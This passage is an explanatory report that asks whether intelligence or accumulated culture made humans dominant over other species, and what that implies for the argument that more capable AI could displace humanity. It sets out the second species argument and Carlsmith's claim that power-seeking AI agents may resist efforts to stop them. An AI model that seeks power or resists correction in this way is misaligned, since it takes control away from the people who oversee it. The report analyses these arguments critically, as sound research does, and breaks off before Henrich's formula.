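# Why intelligence may explain human dominance, and whether machines could exceed human creativity

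## What human dominance, intelligence and creativity mean

Human dominance is the power of humans to decide what happens to other species when their interests conflict with human interests. People choose which forests stay standing, which animals live on farms and how many wolves may live near a town. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent than other animals and invent more. A rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this disagreement more important in practice. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, make the second species argument, which holds that AI more capable than humans could displace them as humans displaced other animals.

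This report asks whether intelligence and inventiveness gave humans their power, and whether machines could become more creative than people. If invention was the source of human power, then anything that invents better than humans might come to hold that power instead. Otherwise, we could infer much less from a machine's originality alone about who ends up in control.

### Measures of human dominance

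The simplest measure of human dominance is biomass, the combined mass of a group's members. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that all wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, or roughly 3 kg for each living person. Wild marine mammals add about 40 million tonnes, more than half of it baleen whales. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million, so wild animals make up less than 6% of the mass of all mammals.

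These numbers are rough because nobody has counted most wild species. The researchers used several hundred species with known populations to build a model that infers the rest. Their 95% range for land mammals is 13 to 38 million tonnes. Critics proposed extrapolating from local population densities instead, which gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that ten species make up about 85% of that mass and that the implied populations are unreasonably high. The dispute matters little for the question of dominance, since even 55 million tonnes is less than a tenth of the mass of livestock.

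The imbalance is fairly recent. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a release on two newer studies, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals together. Wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while humans and domesticated mammals have risen to about 1,100 million. Industrial whaling caused much of the decline at sea.

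Human influence on other large animals goes back much further. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, note that around half of the land mammal species heavier than 40 kg died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that human activity contributed. They estimate that the total mass of wild land mammals before those losses was about seven times today's. They acknowledge that this estimate is shaky, but according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, the media and advocacy groups that repeat it mostly leave out the warning.

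A second measure is the share of plant growth that people take. Ecologists start from net primary production, the carbon that plants fix each year in new growth, and estimate what it would be if nobody used the land. Human appropriation is the growth that people harvest, including losses during harvest, plus the growth that never happens because a field or a road has replaced the natural vegetation. Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, call it a prominent measure of human domination of the biosphere. The newest global figures come from Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*. In 2020, people harvested about 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon and prevented the growth of another 1.4 billion, together 19% of the potential 62.3 billion. The share was 68% on cropland and 15% on grazing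 land, and it ranged from 13% in Russia and Central Asia to 36% in Europe.

An older series by Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, shows the human share rising from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. Comparing the two studies doesn't show that the share has since fallen, because they use different vegetation models and data, and Krausmann and colleagues include the plants lost to fires that people cause.

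Extinctions are the harshest measure of human dominance. *Circling the drain* reports that just under 700 vertebrate species have been recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years. The number across all animals is certainly higher, because small invertebrates can vanish before biologists describe them. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* puts the normal, or background, rate at 0.1 to 1 extinctions per million species per year, and the recent rate at 100 to 1,000 times that. At the top of the background range, a group of 10,000 species would lose one species in a century, and at 100 times that rate it would lose 100.

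### Control and abundance

Even so, humans are not the most plentiful form of life. The table gives estimates from Bar-On and colleagues, who count only the carbon in living things, so their figures are smaller than the live weights above.

| Group | Biomass (billion tonnes of carbon) | Multiple of human biomass |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 |
| Bacteria | 70 | about 1,200 |
| Fish | 0.7 | about 12 |
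| Land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) | 0.2 | about 3 |
| Livestock | 0.1 | about 1.7 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 1 |
| Termites | 0.05 | about 0.8 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | about 0.1 |

Dominance here means getting one's way in a conflict. The people who own a meadow can turn it into a car park without even noticing the ants that live there, and the ants cannot affect the decision. Numbers, mass and length of survival are different kinds of success. Bacteria outweigh people about a thousand times (the bacterial estimate could be off tenfold in either direction) and will very probably outlast them. Ants and termites live on most of the world's land, and writers on insects sometimes call them dominant for that reason.

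A species can be abundant by weight and still have no power over its own future. Cattle and pigs are among the most abundant large animals that have ever lived, and domestic poultry together weigh about three times as much as wild birds. These animals are abundant because humans control them, deciding when they breed, what they eat and when they die.

Biomass is therefore only indirect evidence of dominance. A decline in wild mammals counts as evidence because people got the meat, oil or land they wanted. The share of plant growth that people take is more direct evidence, since other animals cannot eat that growth.

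Human control also has large gaps. Most bacteria live deep underground, in aquifers and below the sea floor, where people barely reach them. Disease-causing microbes still kill people despite efforts to stop them. Damage is also harder to repair than to cause. The Weizmann Institute of Science notes that whale populations have recovered only very partially, about forty years after the ban on commercial hunting of great whales.

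The climate is the most serious gap in human control. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* (Barrett and Armstrong, 2023) describes global warming as a by-product of human success. Better farming feeds more people, more people need more food and energy, and the cycle speeds up without anyone planning it. Each country or firm may be doing what is best for itself given what the others do, yet all of them can still end up worse off. Humanity is not one agent with one plan, and different groups of people have shared its success and its costs very unequally. So "humans control much of the living world" means that human choices settle most conflicts with other species, not that anybody chose the overall outcome. Much of the harm to other species was also a side effect, and the loss of habitat to farms and towns was a major cause.

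### Intelligence

In the argument about machines, intelligence means the ability to predict what will happen and choose actions that achieve a goal, across many kinds of situation. A chess program predicts and chooses extremely well but lacks this range, because it can only play chess. A person of ordinary ability can play a passable game of chess, calm a frightened child and work out why a car will not start.

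This definition concerns only performance, so an intelligent system need not be conscious or have good goals. Nor does it have to be a single brain, since a research institute or an army can predict and act in ways that none of its members could alone. This complicates any simple claim that human intelligence explains human power, because the intelligence could belong to individuals or to groups.

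### Creativity

Psychologists usually define creativity by two necessary conditions, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger call originality and effectiveness in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012) and others call novelty and value. A random string of letters isn't creative because, although it is almost certainly new, it has no value. Nor is a correct copy of a good proof, which is valuable but not new. The standard for value depends on the field. A proof has to be valid, a drug has to work, and a joke has to be funny to somebody.

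The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds a third condition, surprise. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* treats creativity as an aspect of ordinary intelligence that everyone has to a degree. She thinks it is better to ask "how creative, and in which way?" than "creative or not?", and she distinguishes three kinds of creativity.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Putting two ideas side by side is easy, and Boden remarks that a computer could do it for ever. It is harder to find two ideas with an intelligible link that makes the combination worth having, which requires extensive knowledge and judgement.

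Exploratory creativity means finding out what is possible within the fixed rules of an accepted style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space. *Three Types of Creativity*, by the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, gives the example of classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathematicians began with four axioms and spent 150 years working out every case. Du Sautoy reports that Boden believes exploration makes up 97% of human creativity, but he does not explain how this could be measured.

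Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can think what they could not think before. Du Sautoy's example is the square root of minus one. Mathematicians had assumed that no number has a negative square. In the sixteenth century some dropped that assumption, and the new numbers did not contradict the old mathematics. Boden allows for small rule changes as well as radical ones, so the difference between exploring a space and transforming it is a matter of degree. People can reasonably disagree about where a given work falls.

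Boden also separates two meanings of "new". An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is as imaginative as if Shakespeare had never written the line, but Boden adds that she deserves less credit if an adult had already fed her the key ideas. This condition is hard to apply to a machine that has processed a large part of everything people have published. Its output may look new to the reader but closely follow a forgotten page in the training data.

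Boden asks whether computers could produce ideas that at least appear creative. She sets aside the separate objection that no machine can be truly creative, whatever it produces, because it has no consciousness, desires or values of its own. Her approach also makes sense when the worry is about power, since a new weapon or vaccine works equally well whether or not its inventor felt anything.

### How a language model produces text

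Most of the recent evidence on machine creativity concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text. An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is then exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. The program samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose that three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the most likely word is chosen more often. At T = 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%, so unusual words appear more often, as do mistakes. The model first learns these probabilities from a vast body of human writing.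 Developers then usually train it further. They have people rate or compare its answers and adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. They also set it tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and computer programs, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. A finished LLM therefore no longer simply imitates the average of its training text. It has also been trained towards answers that people like and solutions that work, and some of those solutions may be ones that no person ever wrote.

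### Three standards of comparison

"Machines exceed human creativity" can mean quite different things depending on which humans one has in mind.

The easiest standard to test is the average person. Researchers give volunteers and a model the same task and compare their scores. If the model scores higher, the result is real but limited, because most people do not write poems or prove theorems, and volunteers may not try very hard.

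A stricter standard compares machines with the best individuals, such as leading novelists, composers and mathematicians. A small number of people produce much of the lasting work in art and science, so a model could outscore nine people in ten and still add nothing that a specialist would want to keep. This standard is harder to test because there are few such people, they seldom take creativity tests, and judging their work takes other experts and sometimes decades. P-creativity is enough for a comparison with the average person, but H-creativity begins to matter in a comparison with the best.

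The most demanding standard is everything that humanity produces together, including its variety and its slow accumulation. A thousand people asked for a story will write a thousand fairly different stories. If a model asked a thousand times returns close variants of a few, it may beat the average person on each story and still fall far short of the thousand people as a group. Conversely, many fast copies of a model, each less capable than the best human, might together discover more than human researchers do. This standard is also the most relevant to the question of power, because billions of people dominate other species together, using tools and ideas that none of them could have invented alone.

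## The case that intelligence made humans dominant

People dominate other species by acting in groups, but many researchers attribute this power to the human mind. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but they have never built a city or farmed another animal. On this view, human groups achieve more because their members can predict, plan and invent far better than other animals.

### The second species argument

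AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* breaks the argument into separate claims. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Slightly rearranged, the claims are:

1. When humans and other animals want different things, for example from the same piece of land, humans usually get their way. (Historical observation)
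2. Humans get their way because they have greater cognitive abilities. (Historical explanation)
3. Therefore, if another "species" appeared with greater cognitive abilities than humans, humans would lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value. (Prediction from the explanation)
4. AI will become that species. (Prediction about technology)
5. So humans will lose control of the future to AI, and the future will lose most of its value. (Conclusion)

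Few people dispute that humans usually get their way with animals, but they disagree about why. Some credit greater cognitive ability, while others credit cumulative culture. Even if cognitive ability is the right explanation, it doesn't strictly follow that a more capable machine would do to humans what humans did to gorillas.

### How the argument developed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a physical reason to expect minds above the human level. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) repeats the main figures. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times per second, while a modern processor can run at about 2 billion cycles per second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres per second, and optical signals travel about a million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer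 can fill a warehouse. These ratios don't measure intelligence, because a processor cycle and a neuron firing don't amount to the same quantity of thinking, but they make it unlikely that the human brain is the best possible one.

In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not switched humanity off. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them. On this account, the more intelligent side in a conflict wins because it can predict what the other will do and prepare for it.

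In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Most people wish gorillas no harm, yet human decisions about forests and hunting largely determine whether gorillas survive.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the argument more specific in 2020. In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, he expects AI to surpass people at the particular tasks they use to maintain and exert control, and he adds the condition that the AI does not want to obey.

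Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, examined the reasoning most carefully. He starts from things that only humans have made, such as Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, and credits abilities like planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, which he says people use together with inherited culture and technology. He then argues that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to gain power, because power helps with most goals. Such an agent may resist efforts to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist.

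He also separates the premise that humans would lose control from the premise that this would be a catastrophe, while AI Impacts combines them. In 2021 he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. In a 2024 essay, which AI Impacts also quotes, he calls the comparison with animals "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an aid to intuition.

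Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, are far more confident. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) opens with a chapter titled *Humanity's Special Power*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, they divide intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about a desired outcome. This definition applies equally to a hunter, an engineer and a machine. They argue that human intelligence made agriculture and later developments possible.

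Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition builds the conclusion into the premise. If intelligence includes steering, then every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but not clear it. The historical claim could be circular in the same way. If "intelligent" just means "good at getting one's way", then saying that humans got their way because they were intelligent explains nothing. Carlsmith avoids this by using the word only for abilities such as planning, learning and remembering, and explicitly excluding success in achieving objectives. Whether these abilities lead to control is then a factual question, and the answer depends on finding a mechanism.

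### The cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) develops a biological explanation that the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which would be better off keeping it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour or stealth, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, such as greater speed or a liver that breaks the poisons down. Each improvement on one side favours an improvement on the other. Both sides change slowly because they depend on random mutations and on which individuals leave more young.

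Humans can change their side of the contest much faster. A hunter who understands how deer move can work out where to put a snare, watch it fail and move it the next day. Deer that happen to avoid snares may leave more offspring, but the trait takes many generations to spread, and by then the hunters may be using nets. Pinker's central point is that humans develop their attacks in real time, while other organisms can evolve defences only over evolutionary time. This slightly overstates the contrast, because many animals also learn to be wary of hunters within their lifetimes, though learning to run away earlier is a much narrower response than inventing a new weapon.

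Pinker illustrates this with a hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied armadillo burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They lit crusty material from an old termite nest, which burns slowly and smokes heavily, at its entrance and sealed the other exits when smoke came out of them. Then they listened at the ground for movement and dug several holes without success. One man then tore down a vine, tied a knot in the end, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the noise of the knot, marked the place on the surface, dug there and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

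Pinker notes that the hunters inherited some of these methods and improvised others. If they improvised the use of the vine, it was creative by the standard definition, because it was both new and effective. Boden would probably call it combinational creativity, since it combined a vine and a knot with the familiar practice of listening at the ground.

The theory is therefore about invention as much as reasoning. If early humans had reasoned their way to one excellent trap and then stopped, other animals would have had thousands of generations to evolve a defence against it. On this theory, humans kept their advantage by continually inventing methods against which other animals had not yet evolved defences.

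The same mechanism helps explain why humans live almost everywhere. Pinker argues that parkas, kayaks, igloos and harpoons did much more to help the Inuit settle the far north than any genetic changes in body shape. The mechanism also fits the extinctions of large mammals that began about 50,000 years ago. Pinker reports that prehistoric humans are thought to have caused significant extinctions whenever they first entered an ecosystem. These extinctions began long before writing or cities, so at least some human power over other large animals doesn't depend on either.

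Reasoning is only one part of Pinker's explanation. He thinks that know-how, language and cooperation between non-relatives evolved together, and each made the others more useful. People can teach others to fish without losing the skill themselves, whereas they lose any fish they give away. Language makes knowledge easy to share, which gives people a reason to cooperate. Learning still takes a long time. Hunter-gatherer men do not produce as many calories as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32, well after they are fully grown. Pinker takes this as evidence that hunting depends on knowledge. The same figures also fit the rival explanation, since much of that knowledge comes from other people.

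Much of human dominance today depends on science and industry, which raises the question of how a mind that evolved for hunting could produce them. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, reasoned that a hunter has no use for advanced mathematics and concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. Pinker answers that people reuse old abilities on new subjects. They treat the value of a variable like the position of an object, and a cause like a physical push. For example, they say that a meeting "went from 3:00 to 4:00" much as they say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul. By combining such ideas, a mind adapted to objects and forces could learn physics, though Pinker stresses that this does not come easily.

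He also proposes a genetic test of the theory, which predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language or social behaviour should show signs of natural selection in the human line. He cites *ASPM*, a gene whose mutations cause an abnormally small brain, and which shows signs of selection since humans and chimpanzees diverged. This supports the view that human mental abilities are adaptations. It is weaker evidence that intelligence made humans dominant, because natural selection could also have favoured larger brains for learning from other people.

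### Elephants, calculators and a sample of one

If intelligence brings dominance, more intelligent animals should generally dominate less intelligent ones. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them. Carlsmith similarly points out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. A defender of the claim might dismiss both examples because the animals in each pair have little to fight over. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author admits to being no expert, gives a better example. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which are probably less intelligent but sometimes kill them.

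Defenders can accept these cases and reply that intelligence gives a large advantage only above a threshold. Being slightly better at finding food helps an animal survive, but it doesn't enable the animal to make a spear. Large brains also use a lot of energy, make birth more dangerous and are easily injured, so for most species the drawbacks of a bigger brain may outweigh the benefits. People replying to the forum post suggest several possible thresholds, including weapons better than any animal's natural ones, artificial shelter with stored food, and language good enough to preserve knowledge.

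Intelligence may also need the right body and way of life. Pinker points out that human ancestors had grasping hands and walked upright before their brains expanded, so they could quickly turn an idea for a tool into a real one. They ate meat, which is nourishing and takes more cunning to get than leaves, and they lived in groups, where skills could spread. Other animals have only some of the traits that helped humans. An elephant has a trunk but no grammatical language, and an octopus is clever and has eight arms but mostly lives alone.

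This answer is plausible, but it changes the historical claim from "more intelligence brings more power" to "enough intelligence, together with hands and language, brings a great deal of power". It is also hard to test, because nobody has located the threshold except by noting that humans passed it and other animals did not. Nobody knows whether a similar threshold lies above humans. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming there is one, and he considers its existence far from certain.

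One commenter on the forum post questions whether the cleverer side should be expected to win at all, citing the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often avoid serious fights. Two animals want a resource worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers harm C. Hawks always fight, while doves back down from hawks and share with other doves. If C is larger than V, the share of hawks in the population settles at V/C. With V = 2 and C = 8, a quarter of the animals are hawks. Neither type eliminates the other, and intelligence is not a factor in the model.

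Pinker's mechanism suggests that humans don't fit the game's assumption that fighting is dangerous for both sides, because people with traps or bows can attack an animal at little risk to themselves. Once C falls below V, fighting is always the better strategy, so weapons may explain why human conflicts with animals end so differently from most conflicts between animals.

Another objection concerns what counts as cognitive ability. AI Impacts notes that calculators are better at arithmetic than any human but don't dominate anyone. A defender can reply that intelligence requires a range of abilities, which a calculator lacks. Carlsmith grants that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this rules out comparison, since a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses also differ in many ways.

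His reply works when one mind is better in nearly every respect, but it is less useful when each mind has large advantages over the other. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against placing all minds on a single scale, because excelling at one kind of task doesn't show broad ability, and failing at an easy task doesn't rule it out. The defender's best response is to name the abilities that matter. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. These abilities bring power today, but it takes a further argument to show that they, or simpler versions of them, made humans dominant.

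The hardest objection is that only one species has ever become dominant. Humans differ from other animals in intelligence, but also in language, cooperation, hands and length of childhood, and we can't separate these causes with only one case. Pinker concedes that human uniqueness rules out the usual statistical tests. He suggests looking at smaller differences among other animals, where greater intelligence tends to go with larger brains, meat-eating, larger groups and longer childhoods. A defender can add that the mechanism has worked many times, since humans have met unfamiliar animals on several continents and found ways to kill them. But all these meetings involved the same species, so they show that something about humans was decisive, but not which trait it was.

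The timing of humans' rise to power makes the problem worse. In a passage quoted under the forum post, the writer David Chapman says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, though that probably understates what early people could do with fire, cooked food and stone tools. Still, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 300,000 years, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If intelligence caused human power, most of its effects took a very long time to appear.

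The same paper argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that has put its own species at risk of extinction on such a scale. The second species argument is about control, and a species that can destroy itself may still control a great deal. The risk would be a serious objection if the argument claimed that intelligence helps a species last.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, challenged the idea of general intelligence in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He was arguing against the prediction that an AI slightly better than humans would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, but his reasons also bear on human history. Yudkowsky quotes and answers the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*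 (MIRI, 2017).

Chollet claimed that intelligence always depends on the body, surroundings, upbringing and problems of whoever has it. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He wrote that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

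Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem is convincing. The theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds without patterns, but the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession instead updates its estimate with each toss. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) probability of landing heads, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. This rule works for coins with any bias, but if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, its estimate only settles near one third. A person notices the pattern and predicts almost every toss. So one method can be more general than another in the real world, even though none works in every imaginable world. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about the octopus.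 Human intelligence was general enough to take people to the Moon, where none of their ancestors had lived.

His reply about children raised without human culture is more limited. The visual part of the brain does not develop well without light, but that does not mean light contains all the information needed for seeing. Likewise, children have always grown up among other people, so evolution could build brains that rely on this. The comparison shows that such children are not evidence against a powerful inborn capacity, but it does not show that the capacity would bring much power on its own.

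Yudkowsky argues that humans are too similar to one another for Chollet's comparison involving people with very high IQs to reveal much. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but nobody could infer from this that humans would never reach the Moon. This is a good reason not to treat the best human mind as the limit of what is possible. But it depends on the gap between chimpanzees and humans being mainly one of intelligence, which the rival explanation contradicts.

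Chollet argued more broadly that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Yudkowsky responds with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, defeated thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. He concludes that groups of humans often combine their abilities poorly. But Kasparov also drew on knowledge from outside his own brain, because he had studied the games and ideas of earlier players. Yudkowsky himself says that even the most talented person could not be expected to beat a professional at the board game Go after working it out alone.

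Two of Yudkowsky's comparisons face a similar difficulty. To illustrate a large gap in ability, he imagines giving someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. They could not tell that it would cool a house, because they would not know how pressure and temperature are related. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book, compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. In both cases, the weaker side had essentially the same brains as people today but lacked knowledge and equipment that others had not yet produced. A defender of Yudkowsky's view can answer that somebody still had to discover how pressure and temperature are related, and that no number of chimpanzees would have done so.

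## The case that accumulated culture made humans dominant

The rival explanation of human power starts from the point that a person with no inherited knowledge would probably never have discovered how pressure and temperature are related. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average person is probably cleverer than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. But they argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People manage it by learning techniques that earlier generations improved little by little, beyond what any individual could have invented. Researchers often call the network of people who share and improve such knowledge a collective brain.

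Pinker, who defends the cognitive niche, also thinks that learning from others matters, but he and Boyd and colleagues disagree about what people learn. In Pinker's account, some individuals work out how a tool works and why it is better than the alternatives, and everyone else learns this from them with little effort. Boyd and colleagues think that techniques often improve beyond anyone's understanding of why they work. A young hunter copies the bow of the best archer he knows, including details that make no difference, and may never find out which detail gives the arrow its range. If Boyd and colleagues are right, people should often be unable to explain their most useful practices, and intelligent strangers should fail where local people do well.

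### Techniques beyond individual understanding

Boyd and colleagues describe how the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada hunted seals in winter at the breathing holes that seals keep open in the sea ice. Hunters camped where snow covered the ice, because on bare ice the seals would have heard their footsteps. A hunter opened a hole with the end of his harpoon and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. Then he covered most of the hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the remaining gap and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The harpoon had a detachable head on a heavy line, which the hunter held until the seal tired.

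To survive an Arctic winter, people had to know not only how to hunt but also how to make tailored caribou clothing, snow houses that could be 10 to 20 °C inside, and stone lamps that burned seal fat, since there were no trees for firewood. Pinker cites Inuit parkas and kayaks as products of human ingenuity. Boyd and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from similar evidence, because a newcomer would need most of these skills at once and would have little time to invent any of them.

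A person's own reasoning can be dangerous. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, give the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by leaching and toasting it extensively. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm in the long term, so a cook who left out a step to save time would notice nothing wrong with the meal and could reasonably conclude that the step was useless. She avoids the harm only if she trusts the tradition more than her own experience.

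Food taboos in Fiji work in a similar way. Many sea animals in the Fijian diet contain toxins, which are particularly dangerous during pregnancy. Taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat these species, and Boyd and colleagues report that this reduces fish poisoning. Women in the same community share these taboos but explain them differently. They seem to learn the taboos, mainly from women of high standing, without learning a reason for them. Someone may once have understood the danger, though, because a correct explanation could have died out while the taboos survived.

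Experiments suggest that children are well suited to learning of this kind. In the studies that Boyd and colleagues review, an adult opens a complicated puzzle box to get a reward, and some of the adult's actions are plainly unnecessary. Children in both Western and small-scale societies copy all the steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones and are more efficient as a result. But the children's habit is safer for tasks like preparing manioc, where a step can matter even though nobody can see why. Children may also copy an adult exactly for social reasons, such as wanting to please, so the experiments do not show that they all believe the extra steps are useful.

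### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Two Arctic expeditions suggest that intelligence is not enough for people to learn to live in an unfamiliar place, even when they have time and a strong motive. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out from Britain with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. He had a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that all 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region whose animals had fed the Inuit for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. According to Boyd and colleagues, he sought out the local Netsilik, who taught him to catch seals, drive dog sleds and make clothes from animal skins. His crew survived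 and completed the first journey through the passage.

Lack of local knowledge may not fully explain why Franklin's expedition failed. Scurvy and perhaps lead from tinned food may have weakened the men just when they most needed to learn. More than a hundred of them also had to find food together in a region where the Inuit lived in small groups. And people seldom retell stories about explorers who coped well on their own, so the famous cases may exaggerate how often newcomers fail. Even so, Amundsen's crew had teachers, and nobody thinks they survived because they were innately more intelligent.

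The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland offer a better test, because they lost techniques in their own homeland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the community's older, most knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. According to Boyd and colleagues, explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, no bows and arrows and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep heat in. The Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou and could hunt seals for only part of the year. They remembered that the missing tools had existed but did not know how to make them.

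In about 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. The Polar Inuit population, which had been falling, then grew. For about 40 years before the group arrived, people with ordinary human intelligence, a pressing need and a fair idea of what they were missing had not reinvented the kayak. This is strong evidence that individual intelligence cannot easily replace lost knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how humans differ from other animals, because it involves only humans.

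### The limits of imitation

Boyd and colleagues argue that imitation does not help a species outdo others merely by saving people the trouble of working things out. Suppose that people who experiment gain 10 units from finding the right technique but lose 4 in searching for it, for a net gain of 6. While imitators are rare, they mostly copy people who have experimented, so they gain nearly 10, and natural selection favours imitation. As imitators become common, they increasingly copy one another. More of them end up with techniques that suited an earlier climate or a different valley, and their average gain falls. Once it reaches 6, imitation no longer has an advantage and stops spreading. Everyone then gains 6 on average, the same as if nobody had ever imitated.

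The numbers are invented, but the result holds in a range of evolutionary models. Imitation makes a whole population better adapted only if it also helps people produce better techniques. People can do this by experimenting when the evidence is clear and copying others when it is not. Small improvements can also add up. If a bow-maker makes small random changes to the dimensions of a fairly good bow, about half will improve it, while most large random changes will make it worse. Someone who learns to make a good bow can therefore improve it more easily than someone designing one from scratch. People can also compare several teachers and copy the most successful, even without knowing why that teacher succeeds.

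### A model of how skills decline

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) used this preference for successful teachers to explain how a population could lose skills it once had. In his model, N people learn a craft such as net-making by trying to copy the best net-maker. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The most common result falls short of the best net-maker's skill by α (alpha), and β (beta) measures how much the results vary. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

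The average result on this curve is 0.577β higher than the most common result, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the best net-maker. The best of N people is in turn expected to be β × ln N above the average, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. In each generation, then, copying the best person raises average skill by β × ln N, and the imperfections of copying lower it by α − 0.577β. Together these give the formula in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*:

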